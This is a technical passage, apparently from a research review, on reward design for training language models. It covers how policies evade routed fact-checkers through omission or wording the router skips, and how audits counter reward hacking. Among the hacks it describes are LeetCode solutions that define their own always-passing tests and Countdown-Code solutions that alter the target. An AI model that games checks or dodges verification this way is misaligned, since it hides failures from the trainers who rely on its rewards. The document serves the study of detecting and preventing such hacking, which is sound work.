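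Random misreading at rates of 15% or 30% did as much harm as overlooking padding, but a trainer would have noticed the misreading because the reward was poor. With the verifiers that overlooked padding, the policy learned to cite nearly everything, and its reward was almost perfect while its true score fell below its starting value. A routed reward with a generous unchecked score could hide failures in the same way, since it would overrate something a policy can easily do.

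In both runs where the verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, explanations became about ten words shorter while citing more features. Their length therefore would not have revealed the padding, and finding it required counting what the verifier did not check.

The size of these losses is less certain than their direction. When Arunkumar and colleagues used different software, models and settings to repeat the test of whether citations could settle the decision, the loss was positive in all ten runs but only between 0.017 and 0.096. Three of those losses were within two standard errors of zero. Five planned attempts to explain the smaller losses were inconclusive.

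Their least demanding test requires no training. Before each run, they gave the verifier pairs of explanations with known true scores and measured how often it ranked the worse one higher, counting a tie as half. The rate was 50.4%, about chance, for the verifier that tested only the decision, and 20.8% for the one that tested whether the citations could settle the decision.

A trainer could do the same with a complete routed reward, including the router. For the Opera House prompt, the pairs would come from a correct date, a false date, a vague sentence and a padded answer. If the vague sentence often beats the correct date, the trainer should change the reward before training starts. A good result is less informative because it covers only the responses somebody thought to write.

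### What to record during training

Four measurements together can come close to detecting evasion in a routed reward, though no single measurement can detect it. The following protocol adapts the methods above, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

The simplest measurement is the call rate, the share of responses on which the router runs each verifier. The trainer should record it separately for each type of prompt. Suppose the fact checker runs on 90% of responses to date questions and 10% of wedding toasts. A batch split evenly between them has a call rate of 50%, and a batch with three toasts for every date question has a rate of 30%, even if the policy has not changed. The trainer can avoid this problem by using the same set of test prompts at every checkpoint. It should also record how often each verifier finds anything to test. If routing depends only on the prompt, evasion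 would appear only in this second measurement.

The trainer also needs to know what the skipped verifiers would have found. An audit runs the strict check on a random share of the responses that the router skipped. The audit's result must stay out of the reward, because otherwise the audit changes the incentive it is meant to measure. Audits that do change the reward are a possible remedy, but they have their own problems. Re-checking a random sample during training is already practical. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a system that, with a fixed probability, sends each answer its rules reject to a small language model, to estimate how many correct answers the rules miss.

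The sample must be large enough to show a change in the error rate. With 400 audits at each of two checkpoints, a rise from 10% to 15% is only about twice its standard error, so smaller changes would be hard to tell from chance. If a trainer audits some types of prompt more heavily, each result needs a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, as Moya and colleagues explain for a related estimate. Errors in responses with no chance of selection remain unknown, however many others the trainer audits.

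With these audits, the trainer can compare the error rates of checked and skipped responses. Suppose that early in training the router checks 60% of responses, with errors in 20% of the checked responses and 5% of the skipped ones. The overall error rate is 14%. Later the router checks 30%, with errors in 10% of the checked responses and 20% of the skipped ones. The overall rate has risen to 17%, but someone who saw only the checked responses would conclude that the error rate had halved.

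A gap in error rates between checked and skipped responses at one point in training is weak evidence of evasion, since a good router skips the responses that are less likely to need a check. The warning sign is a rising error rate among skipped responses to the same prompts. But if the overall error rate is falling, the router may simply be sending the remaining errors to a different group.

Error rates don't measure omissions, so the trainer also needs to count claims. For each test prompt, the trainer should list the facts that a good answer must contain, then record how many appear, how many other checkable claims there are, and how many sentences are hedged. The program that extracts the claims should differ from the one used in the reward, or both may overlook the same wording. A rise or fall in the total number of claims is not enough to show whether answers improved. The total fell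 in Wang and colleagues' factuality experiments and rose in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric runs, and neither change was a simple improvement.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors in reinforcement learning, finds that learned verifiers lose accuracy as the policy changes. People should therefore check the audit's grades by re-grading some of the responses at several points in the run, particularly those in styles that were rare at the start.

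### Why a falling call rate proves nothing alone

A router may call a verifier less often because there is less to verify. For example, the policy may have stopped adding doubtful facts to wedding toasts, or an uncertainty router may have fewer unfamiliar comparisons to send to its stronger judge. A steady rate doesn't rule out evasion, because a check can run on every response and find no date in any of them. Hacking could even raise the rate under a reward like Huang and colleagues'.

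*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct figures on call rates, from training a policy to operate desktop software. The reward uses a judge, a language model that reads the policy's actions and its latest screenshots. The judge can give a verdict at once or call a probe, a second model that inspects the live computer for evidence the screenshots lack, such as the contents of a saved file. This is response-dependent routing, because the policy's actions determine what the judge sees. A separate program recorded whether each task actually succeeded.

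The researchers trained the policy twice from the same starting point. In one run the judge was an ordinary model with instructions, and in the other they had first trained it to decide when to probe. They froze both judges while the policy learned.

| During policy training | Judge with instructions only | Trained judge |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to call the probe | 5.70% | 4.28% |
| Agreement with the true outcome | 77.8% | 81.4% |
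| False negatives | 10.0% | 4.6% |
| Verdicts left uncertain | 1.9% | 0.4% |

The trained judge called the probe less often than the other judge and was right more often, which shows that a more accurate reward can come with fewer checks. However, this comparison is between two judges, not two stages of one policy.

The averages also imply that many failures went unprobed. The trained judge disagreed with the true outcome in 18.6% of attempts. False negatives and uncertain verdicts can account for at most about 5 percentage points of that, so the judge must have accepted failures in roughly 14% of attempts. It tried to call the probe in only about 4% of attempts, so at least 9% were probably failures that earned the full reward without a probe.

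The judge's training helps explain this. The judge earned 1.0 for a correct verdict without the probe and 0.7 with it, and lost 0.7 for a wrong verdict without the probe and 0.3 with it. Even if a probe would make its verdict 95% reliable, the judge gets a higher expected reward by skipping it whenever it is already more than about 79% sure. A policy could therefore escape inspection by leaving the screen in a state that usually means success.

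It is unknown whether the policy learned to do this, because the paper gives only one call rate for each run, with no curve over time, and doesn't separate errors on probed attempts from errors on the rest. The trained judge's lead in agreement shrank from 4.2 points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second, but that change is too small and indirect to be evidence of evasion.

### Telling evasion from honest abstention

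A trainer may want some omissions, since leaving out an unknown date is better than inventing one. Evasion is a concern when the policy learns to leave out facts it knows. The trainer can test whether the policy knows an omitted fact by asking for it directly.

The test begins before reinforcement learning, with prompts that call for a particular fact whose answer the trainer has. For each one, the trainer asks the starting model a bare question, such as "In what year did the Sydney Opera House open?", ten times. Facts that it gets right at least eight times count as known, and those it gets right no more than twice count as unknown. At each checkpoint, the trainer records how often the policy's full responses leave out facts from each group. These invented figures show how the results could differ:

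| | Known facts left out | Unknown facts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| After training, if the policy abstains where it is ignorant | 5% | 60% |
| After training, if it evades | 50% | 60% |

The trainer should also ask the current policy the question on its own. If it now gives the wrong year for a fact it used to get right, training may have damaged its knowledge, which is a different problem. If it gives the right year but leaves it out of full responses, missing knowledge doesn't explain the omission.

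A policy that has learned to avoid answering may still do so when the trainer asks only the bare question. Che and colleagues' model, for example, refused easy questions that it could still answer when forced. The trainer can force an answer by supplying the opening words, such as "It opened in", and letting the policy finish the sentence. Multiple-choice questions would also work if the trainer adjusts the results for lucky guesses.

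Omitting an unknown fact isn't always honest. The vague Opera House sentence gives the reader no hint that the writer doesn't know the date. The trainer should therefore count admissions of ignorance separately from vague sentences, even when the reward treats them alike.

Another innocent explanation is that a model may recall a year when asked for it alone but fail to produce it in the middle of a paragraph. That weakness would exist before training and under any reward. The evidence for evasion is therefore that the policy omits more facts it knows after training than before, and that this increase is larger when its wording can affect the checks. Showing this requires a second policy trained in the same way, except that its wording cannot affect the checks.

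### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have reported both a response-reading router's call rate during online training and the errors in the responses it skipped. *Checking the Checkers* finds no training studies of agentic verification, in which the verifier gathers evidence for itself, although *VeriCUA* now seems to be one. The VeriCUA logs may already contain much of the missing data, since the researchers recorded every decision by the judge along with the true outcome. Plotting the call rate over time, and the false acceptances with and without a probe, would be a good start.

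A full test would train several policies from the same starting model on the same prompts, changing only the rule for when the reward runs the fact checker.

| Training condition | What decides whether the fact checker runs | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Response-reading router | The response | This is where routing evasion could occur |
| Matched random calls | Chance, with as many calls per prompt type and batch as the response-reading router makes | It provides the same amount of checking, but wording cannot affect who gets checked |
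| Prompt-only router | The prompt | Any evasion must work by leaving the checker nothing to test |
| Constant checking | Nothing, because it always runs | It shows what the policy learns when it cannot avoid a call |
| No fact checker | Nothing, because it never runs | It shows how vague the policy becomes from the base reward alone |

The comparison with random calls matters most. Xu and colleagues used a similar control for their uncertainty router but reported only totals. A copy of the response-reading router would also read responses from every other condition, without affecting their rewards. If the policy learns to evade routing, the router's call rate should fall further for the policy trained against it than for the one trained with random calls. Audits of the skipped responses should also find more false claims or more missing known facts.

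Researchers should repeat the comparison with a low unchecked score and a high one. If the incentive to avoid checks is causing the change, the high score should produce more evasion, mainly on facts the policy often gets wrong. A change of the same size at both scores would suggest another cause, such as a general drift in style.

The runs would have to be long. Huang and colleagues' policy behaved normally for about 450 iterations before its reward diverged from GPT-4o's score, whereas Xu and colleagues' runs ended after 76 batches. The number of evasive responses at the start also matters, so one set of runs could begin with an ordinary model and another with a model that has first imitated a small share of vague answers. If evasion appeared only in the second set, that would show that the reward can sustain evasion, but not that a policy would discover it unaided.

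Each condition also needs several runs with different random seeds. Mahmoud and colleagues were able to run only one per configuration, and Arunkumar and colleagues' losses varied greatly between setups. If the call rates of the response-reading and random conditions remained similar across long runs, at both unchecked scores, that would be good evidence that this router was hard for this policy to evade. It would be weaker evidence about a stronger policy, which might find a weakness that the first one missed.

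## Running the checks on every response

The simplest defence against routing evasion is to stop responses from influencing which checks they get, or to remove the reward for avoiding those checks. Constant checking removes the influence by running every verifier on every response, and prompt-only routing removes it by running the same verifiers on the whole group. A designer can also keep a router that reads the response, and remove the reward by giving a low score to any response that escapes the check when the prompt calls for checkable content.

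With a response-reading router, a policy can avoid the fact check on the Opera House prompt by leaving out the year, which lowers its base reward by h. It may also be able to state a year in wording that the router tends to skip, which may not lower its base reward at all. The table applies the earlier inequality to both cases, with h = 0.1 for the first and h = 0 for the second. As before, q is the chance that the policy's year is right and d is the unchecked score. The thresholds are derived from the inequality, not measured in an experiment.

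| Design | Leaving out the year pays if q is below | Wording that the router skips pays if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| Response-reading router, d = 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Constant checking, with 0 for finding nothing | 0.45 | Not possible |
| Prompt-only routing, fact checker selected, with 0 for finding nothing | 0.45 | Not possible |
| Response-reading router, d = −1 | Never | Never |

Checking every response makes a bigger difference when the base reward penalizes vagueness more. With h = 0.6, leaving out the year increases the reward only below 0.2, but wording that evades the router still increases it up to 0.5.

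On prompts where it selects the fact checker, prompt-only routing gives the same protection as checking every response. On other prompts, every response in the group gets the same unchecked score, which has no effect on the advantages. The policy gains nothing by avoiding the check, but it also isn't penalized for false claims, such as a wedding toast that says the Opera House opened in 1968.

Because unchecked responses score low, the router's mistakes reduce the reward more. If the router skips one in ten responses that do state a year, a policy that is right 60% of the time averages 0.08 instead of 0.2. That is still far above the −1.1 for leaving the year out, so training would favour wording that the router detects. But a classifier must first decide, from the prompt alone, whether an answer needs facts. If it wrongly marks the toast as factual, the policy will learn to put dates in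 toasts.

### What constant checking costs

Xu and colleagues timed their uncertainty router on two benchmarks, sending the least familiar pairs to DeepSeek-R1.

| Benchmark | Pairs judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 107 | 87.3 |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 609 | 91.6 |
| RewardBench | All | 1,113 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | None | 518 | 68.0 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 3,007 | 81.9 |
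| RM-Bench | All | 5,642 | 88.1 |

On RewardBench, judging the least familiar 42.5% of pairs added 4.3 points, while judging the rest added only 0.7. Each step took about 500 seconds. On RM-Bench, whose responses are designed to mislead by style, judging the rest added 6.2 points. Selective checking therefore works well only while the faster model does well on the pairs it keeps. A policy that learned to make familiar-looking mistakes would make its training data more like RM-Bench.

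The times also depend on hosting, since the remote judge accepted 200 requests a minute. At the RewardBench speed, judging all roughly 117,000 pairs in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs would have taken about 11 hours, compared with a little over two hours for the 21,363 pairs above their lowest threshold.

Looking up facts can take even longer. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared their reward with one based on FActScore. In each training step, the policy took about 35 seconds to write its responses, and FActScore took about 1,056 seconds to check them. More hardware can shorten the checks, as it did for Chen and colleagues.

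### Checks where they do not belong

Running a verifier on a response it doesn't suit can also add errors. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, the cheap model alone scored 95.8%, using the strong judge on selected pairs scored 98.3%, and using it on every pair scored 95.5%. The strong judge must have overturned some of the cheap model's correct decisions. On the harder chat questions, however, using the strong judge on every pair beat using it selectively by 4.6 points.

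*Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) studied this kind of damage in a model answering questions, not in a reward used for training. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question, and in a second call it devised at least two checks of its answer and was told to change the answer only if a check failed. For selective verification, a trained classifier picked the answers that a second call was likely to fix.

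| Test | Accuracy without verification (%) | Always verifying (%) | Selective (%) | Right answers turned wrong, always verifying (% of questions) | The same, selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 59.0 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.4 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 1.25 | 0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.5 | 72.3 | Not reported | 5.9 | Not reported |

The small accuracy gain from verifying selectively on MATH500 could be due to chance, but the fall in spoiled answers was statistically significant. On GSM8K, 38 of the 1,319 first attempts ran out of tokens, and verification raised their accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%. Among the attempts that had finished, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%. Much of the benefit therefore came from having extra tokens to finish. Doubling the first attempt's token limit brought accuracy to 76.0% on MATH500 and 94.5% on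 GSM8K, without a second call.

A verifier in a reward cannot change an answer, so its closest equivalent error is to make a good response lose its lead over a worse one. The comparison with Qwen3-4B is loose, because that model was checking its own work, while a fact checker has outside evidence. But in both cases, when nearly all responses are already correct, there are few errors to catch and many correct responses that the check could get wrong.

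Suppose a batch of wedding toasts contains 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false. The fact checker rejects 18 of the false claims, but it also rejects 49 (5%) of the true ones, because personal details such as how the couple met aren't on any web page. If each rejection deducts a point, the policy will learn to leave personal details out of toasts, mostly because of the checker's mistakes. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also magnify a small penalty when the toasts otherwise score alike.

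This is a good reason to prefer prompt-only routing to constant checking if the router can reliably recognize a toast.

### A checker that runs and finds little

None of this forces the policy to make claims worth checking. Wang and colleagues ran their checker on every response, and their models still learned to make far fewer claims.

Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using a second model that scored every claim from 0 to 1 for truthfulness without searching. The reward was the average of those scores, or 0, the lowest possible, if the response made no claims. This discourages responses without claims, but a response with one safe claim can get as high a reward as one with thirty.

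On LongWiki, a test of long factual answers, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724. Recall, which is the number of supported facts divided by a target of 32 and capped at 1, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. The paper describes a severe loss of recall, but compared with the untrained model, recall fell only on LongWiki and rose slightly on the other two benchmarks that measured it. On those two, a language model judge still preferred the untrained model's answers most of the time.

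### Checklists written in advance

One remedy is to decide what an answer must cover before the policy writes it. For each training question, Li and colleagues sampled eight answers from the untrained model, extracted the claims and looked them up in Wikipedia. They kept the supported claims, removed duplicates and minor points, and ended up with a checklist of about 11 items per question. During training, another model compares the response with the list and labels each item as consistent, contradictory or missing. If C, X and M are the numbers of items with each label, two of the reward terms are

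$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{C}{C+X+M} \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{C}{C+X}$$

The precision term is 0 if the response addresses no item on the list. The reward includes the average truthfulness score as a third term, because checking against the list misses false claims about anything not on it. It also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format.

Suppose a question about the building's history has a ten-item checklist, and a response gets six items right and leaves out the other four. If the policy adds the opening year correctly, the recall term rises from 0.6 to 0.7. If it gets the year wrong, recall stays at 0.6 and precision falls from 1 to 6/7. When the two terms have equal weight, adding the year raises their expected total if the probability that it is right is above about 0.59. When recall has twice the weight of precision, the threshold is about 0.42. A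 designer can therefore use the weights to set how sure the policy should be before it states a fact. But if a response has covered nothing yet, any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected total, whatever the weights.

The table shows the main weightings that Li and colleagues tried, with the weights in the order recall, precision and truthfulness. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on LongFact, another test of long answers.

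| Weights | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.661 | 0.435 | |
| Checklist only (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0 |
| Truthfulness only (0, 0, 1) | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8 |
| All three (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6 |

The combination improved precision without losing recall, which is good evidence that a checklist counteracts omission. By comparison, training the same model on FActScore lowered LongWiki recall to 0.532. The checklist reward was also much faster, at about 127 seconds per step, because the Wikipedia lookups happen before training. This preparation took about 20 hours, which the faster training makes up for after about 80 steps.

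The list covers only what the untrained model produced in its eight answers. If none of them gave the right opening year, the list has no year, and the policy can omit the year without penalty. The list can also require facts that the policy usually gets wrong, because a fact that the model states correctly one time in ten has a 57% chance of appearing in at least one of eight answers.

Li and colleagues also tried a version that applied the truthfulness model only to claims outside the checklist. It scored slightly worse on nearly every measure, which they attribute to gaps in the checklists. The formula may also have contributed, because it gives full marks for truthfulness when a response makes no claims outside the checklist, even if the response makes no claims at all.

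For some prompts, the checklist would be empty. A wedding toast has no required facts, and a Wikipedia snapshot from July 2025 can't support a claim about a later event. The recall formula then divides by zero, so the designer must either leave the prompt out of training or score it without a checklist, which again leaves omissions unpenalized. The training questions all called for factual answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work on a mixture that included toasts.

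### Coverage of human answers

The required content can also come from people. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle customers' questions about a referral programme, using human operators' replies to the same customers as references. An automated check found that the knowledge base and customer records available to the policy fully supported 74.8% of the operators' claims. The researchers used only supported claims as targets, because rewarding the rest would have taught the policy to state things it couldn't verify.

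Apart from a separate rule for replies without text, the final reward is

$$R = \min\bigl(1,\; p\,(0.3 + 0.7c) + 0.2\,p\,k\bigr)\cdot w$$

Here p is precision, a judge's score for how well the retrieved evidence supports the policy's claims. Coverage, c, is the share of the targets that the reply includes, and the reward can lower c if the reply doesn't meet the customer's need. The term k is the share of relevant knowledge base sections that the policy retrieved, and w reduces the reward when the output breaks rules or is too long.

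A reply without factual claims has a precision of at most 0.6. If it also covers none of the targets, it earns at most 0.18 before the retrieval bonus, compared with 0.65 for a fully accurate reply that covers half of them. Passing a customer to a human operator earns nothing unless the conversation meets set conditions. The reward thus gives each obvious way of avoiding an answer a low unchecked score.

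The reward includes the retrieval bonus because the policy also influenced the evidence used to check its responses. In earlier runs without the bonus, the policy almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns instead.

Stoianov and colleagues compared several rewards on 500 conversations. One judge flagged text answers that contained unsupported claims or distortions, or that broke rules, and another decided whether each outcome addressed the customer's need.

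| Reward | Text answers flagged (%) | Customer's need addressed (%) | Outcomes that were text answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| Precision only | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage only | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and coverage | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |
| Final reward | 8.6 | 71.5 | 88.9 |

The paper calls the precision-only policy evasive and suggests that it gave short replies, left parts of requests unanswered or deferred to humans. More deferral can't be the main reason for the drop from 89.0% to 61.8%, because this policy gave more text answers than the untrained model did. Any evasion must have been mostly in the text itself, but the paper doesn't report how many claims the answers contained.

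Adding coverage brought the share of needs addressed back up by 6.5 points. The share rose more, from 60.5% to 70.5%, when the researchers later replaced a general score for following rules with ten specific checks and an explicit penalty for missing the customer's need. They kept the same formula for precision and coverage.

In a test with real customers, the trained system closed 80.8% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 63.3% for the company's older bot. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

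This method needs a human operator's reply for every training prompt, and the policy may leave out whatever the operator left out. If none of the operator's claims passed the automated check, the reward replaces coverage with a judge's assessment of whether the policy's reply met the customer's need. Training can then continue on those prompts, but without a list of facts the reply must contain.

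### When "I don't know" is the best answer

Suppose the prompt is "How many people were inside the Sydney Opera House at noon on 3 March 1981?" There is probably no record, so the best answer is "I don't know." A component that reads only the prompt would probably classify this as a request for a checkable number. If unchecked responses score −1, "I don't know" earns −1 and may lose some base reward too. An invented number also earns −1 if the checker rejects it, but it earns more if the checker wrongly accepts it, so training favours inventing a number.

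Li and colleagues' formulas have the same problem. The honest answer scores 0 for truthfulness because it contains no claims, while an invented number gets whatever score the truthfulness model assigns it.

Stoianov and colleagues' reward counts coverage as at least 0.5 when a simple rule identifies a response as an honest refusal of a request that can't be answered. A refusal without factual claims can then receive up to 0.39 instead of 0.18, before the bonus and penalties. The paper doesn't explain how the rule recognizes such refusals or test the reward without the rule. If the rule relies on set phrases, a policy could learn to use them on requests it could have answered.

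A more general scoring rule follows from the inequality, although nobody appears to have tested it in this form. It gives −1 to a vague sentence and a separate score, a, to an explicit admission of ignorance. If the designer wants the policy to answer only when it is right more than a share t of the time, then a should be 2t − 1 + h. With t = 0.3 and h = 0.1, a is −0.3, and the average rewards are:

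| | Policy right 60% of the time | Policy right 20% of the time | No record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a specific answer | +0.2 | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Says it doesn't know | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Writes a vague sentence | −1.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

The vague sentence never scores best, and the admission scores best only when the policy is unlikely to be right. For longer answers, the same rule could apply to each checklist item, with "admitted" as a fourth label alongside "consistent", "contradictory" and "missing". An admission should count only for the fact it names. Otherwise a policy could open with a disclaimer and fill the rest with easy facts, as the response about Diego Suarez did.

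Rewarding admissions also risks spreading them to easy questions, as happened with refusals in Che and colleagues' model. A designer could lower a to −1 for prompts that the starting model reliably answers. This can be set before training because it doesn't depend on the response. But dividing by the standard deviation can cancel the larger penalty, so the designer should also drop that division, as Stoianov and colleagues did.

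## Random and targeted audits

A trainer who can't check every response can still audit a share of those the router skips. The audits in this section lower the reward of any response that fails, so the policy gains less reward by escaping the routine check. Audits used only for measurement don't have this effect.

### How often to audit

Suppose a hack, a response that passes the cheap check without being correct, earns a if no audit catches it and c if one does. An ordinary failure earns b. If each hack has an independent chance p of an audit, it earns a − p(a − c) on average, which is less than a failure earns only if

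$$p > \frac{a-b}{a-c}$$

This threshold is a simple expected-value calculation, not a published result. In one of their coding tasks, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, used rewards of a = 3.5, b = 0.5 and c = −2.5, which put the threshold at 0.5. Auditing a third of the hacks (p = 0.33) would leave a hack worth 1.52 on average, three times as much as a failure. (Despite the shared surname, this is not the group that built the checklists.)

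A heavier penalty lowers the threshold. With c = −11.5, it would be 0.2. If a caught hack earned the same reward as a failure, the threshold would be 1, so hacking would have a higher expected reward unless every response were audited.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that frequent audits with mild penalties worked better than rare audits with severe ones, even when the expected penalty was the same. It compared audits of 2%, 5% and 20% of responses, with penalties of 50, 20 and 5 points respectively. Each combination has an expected penalty of 1 point, so by that calculation all three should deter equally well.

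Normalizing advantages within a group also limits the effect of a larger penalty. In a group of two responses, one hack and one failure, dividing by the standard deviation gives the hack an advantage of +0.71 if it escapes and −0.71 if an audit catches it, whatever the size of the penalty. Its average advantage is therefore negative only if p is above one half. In a group of 16, even a very large penalty can't push an advantage below −3.75.

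The calculation also treats the audit rate as fixed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a "paradox of penalties" from the theory of inspection games, in which the inspector also chooses how often to inspect. A larger penalty then leads to fewer inspections, while the compliance rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. Similarly, if a trainer cuts audits whenever hacking looks rare, a larger penalty could lead to fewer audits without reducing hacking.

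### Two coding tasks with loopholes

Li and colleagues tested audits on two tasks whose low-compute checks have known loopholes. The first, which Wong, Engels and Nanda built for *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), uses LeetCode programming problems. If a response defines its own run_tests function, the grader runs that instead of the problem's tests, so the policy can pass by writing tests that always succeed.

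In the second task, Countdown-Code, the policy must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes both the expression and the target into a solution file, so it can cheat by changing the target to whatever its expression equals. A strict check exposes the hack in both tasks, by running the problem's real tests in the first and by comparing the solution with the original numbers and target in the second.

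| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Prompts per step, responses per prompt | 16, 16 | 32, 8 |
| Reward for passing the cheap check (a) | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a well-formed failure (b) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Main reward for a caught hack (2b − a) | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of passing responses audited | 33% | 28% |

Every run lasted 40 training steps and started from a policy that already hacked in about a quarter of its responses. The experiments therefore show whether audits can reverse established hacking, but not whether they can keep it from developing.

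In LeetCode, the policy can attempt the hack and still try to solve the problem. A response that defines its own tests but also contains a correct solution passes the strict check and keeps the full reward of 3.5. If the solution is wrong, defining the tests may still earn a high reward. The threshold therefore compares a hack with a failure, not with the average honest attempt. Without audits, 98.3% of responses in the last ten steps defined their own tests, including every correct response.

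### Which responses to audit

An escaped hack gets the largest advantage when few other responses in its group pass. In a LeetCode group of 16, a single passing response has an advantage of 3.75. If eight responses pass, each has an advantage of about 0.97, and if twelve pass, about 0.56. Auditing a whole group takes one strict check per passing response, so a group with a single pass needs only one check.

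Li and colleagues sorted the groups in each batch by their number of passing responses. They audited every pass in the groups with the fewest, then moved up the list until they had used their budget, a fixed share of all the passes in the batch. They proved that, for a fixed policy, this order leaves hacks with the smallest total advantage of any design that audits whole groups, chooses them by pass count alone and gives every caught hack the same reward. The proof also assumes that the value of a check does not increase with the number of passes in the group.

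For comparison, they spent the same share of passes on random whole groups and on random single responses. The table gives LeetCode results from three runs of each design and one run without audits. Late hacking is the share of responses in the last ten steps that passed only by hacking.

| Audits | Late hacking (%) | Late responses defining their own tests (%) | Strict checks used |
|---|---|---|---|
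| None | 53.40 | 98.3 | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 45.62–55.78 | 90.9–93.0 | About 2,650 on average |
| Whole groups at random | 36.33–51.68 | 83.7–94.5 | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0.00–0.16 | 0.1–0.4 | 1,314–1,385 |

The failure of random audits fits the threshold of one half, since the audited share was only a third. The targeted rule audits the same overall share but includes every pass in the groups with the fewest passes. Hacking therefore always loses where it would otherwise have gained most, and the policy seems to apply what it learned there to other problems. Targeted audits also caught hacks more often in the first five steps, 55% to 63% of the time compared with 44% to 46% for random groups. The targeted rule then needed fewer checks as hacking disappeared, because fewer responses passed.

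The difference persisted on held-out problems, where the policies trained with random group audits hacked in 49% to 62% of responses and those trained with the targeted rule hacked in at most 0.3%. The rates of correct answers did not detectably differ, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the hacking. In Countdown-Code, a single run with random group audits ended with a late hacking rate of 50.12%, compared with 0.08% for the targeted rule.

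Targeted audits still need a large enough budget. In LeetCode, the targeted rule left late hacking at 40.2% and 45.0% in two runs at a budget of 0.1, but it succeeded in both runs at 0.2. A penalty of −11.5 at the lower budget worked only briefly. Hacking fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20, rose to 10.2% by the end of the run, and reached 44.9% within ten steps when the researchers continued the run with a fresh optimizer. A 40-step window can therefore make a temporary effect look lasting. Nobody has tested the successful designs over longer runs or on larger models.

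A trainer may be able to predict some failures. Li and colleagues took about 1,000 prompts, sampled responses from the starting policy and added up the advantages that each audit design would give to hacks. They predicted that hacking would disappear if the total was negative and persist if it was positive. The prediction was right in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 where they recorded it beforehand. But a more negative total didn't guarantee a better result. One design that lowered the total ended with 47.81% late hacking, compared with 31.25% for the targeted rule from the same later starting point.

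### What a caught hack should earn

The reward for a caught hack mattered as much as the choice of groups. Li and colleagues use the term "reflected penalty" for a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for an escaped hack and b is the reward for an ordinary failure. This puts a caught hack as far below an ordinary failure as an escaped hack is above it.

For example, in a LeetCode group with four hacks and twelve failures, each hack gets a reward of 3.5 and each failure gets 0.5 before any audit. The mean is 1.25, so the hacks are 2.25 above it and training reinforces them. If the trainer catches all four hacks and gives them 0.5, every response has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If each caught hack gets −2.5 instead, the mean falls to −0.25 and the hacks are 2.25 below it, so training discourages them as strongly as it would have reinforced them without the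 audit.

When the researchers audited the eight lowest-pass groups at each step and gave caught hacks the same reward as failures, late hacking was 46.37%, no better than when they audited eight random groups. With the reflected penalty and the same rule for choosing groups, it was 0.04%. The exact size of the penalty seems less important. A penalty of −0.25, only slightly below the reward for a failure, also ended hacking in a single run that audited a third of the passes with the targeted rule, although the expected-value threshold for that penalty would be an audit rate of 0.8. Normalization explains most of the gap between these two rates, because in a group of hacks and failures, giving hacks any reward below the reward for a failure reverses the advantages almost completely.

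Even auditing every passing response did not reliably end hacking when a caught hack received the same reward as a failure. Three such runs finished with 1.37%, 8.36% and 21.09% late hacking, while three with the reflected penalty finished with none. Correct responses that define their own tests probably contribute, because they still receive full reward, which reinforces the habit. In a routed system, a trainer who introduces constant checking after a policy has learned to evade might likewise stop rewarding evasion without quickly eliminating it.

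### Weighting random audits

Another way to make up for a low audit rate is inverse-propensity weighting, which divides the effect of each audit by the probability that it would happen. An unaudited hack keeps its reward of a. A caught one receives

$$a + \frac{c-a}{p}$$

On average, a hack then earns (1 − p)a + p[a + (c − a)/p] = c, the same as if the trainer audited every response. The method is therefore unbiased, and it removes the deterrence threshold because the average is c for any audit rate above zero. At the Countdown-Code rate of 0.28, with c = −0.8, a caught hack receives −5.94.

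The method is biased if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has four hacks and four failures, and the trainer catches one hack. The penalty of −5.94 increases the standard deviation so much that the caught hack's advantage is only −2.42. Each of the three uncaught hacks gets +0.59, more than the +0.17 for a failure. In a run with this normalization, late hacking was 19.06%.

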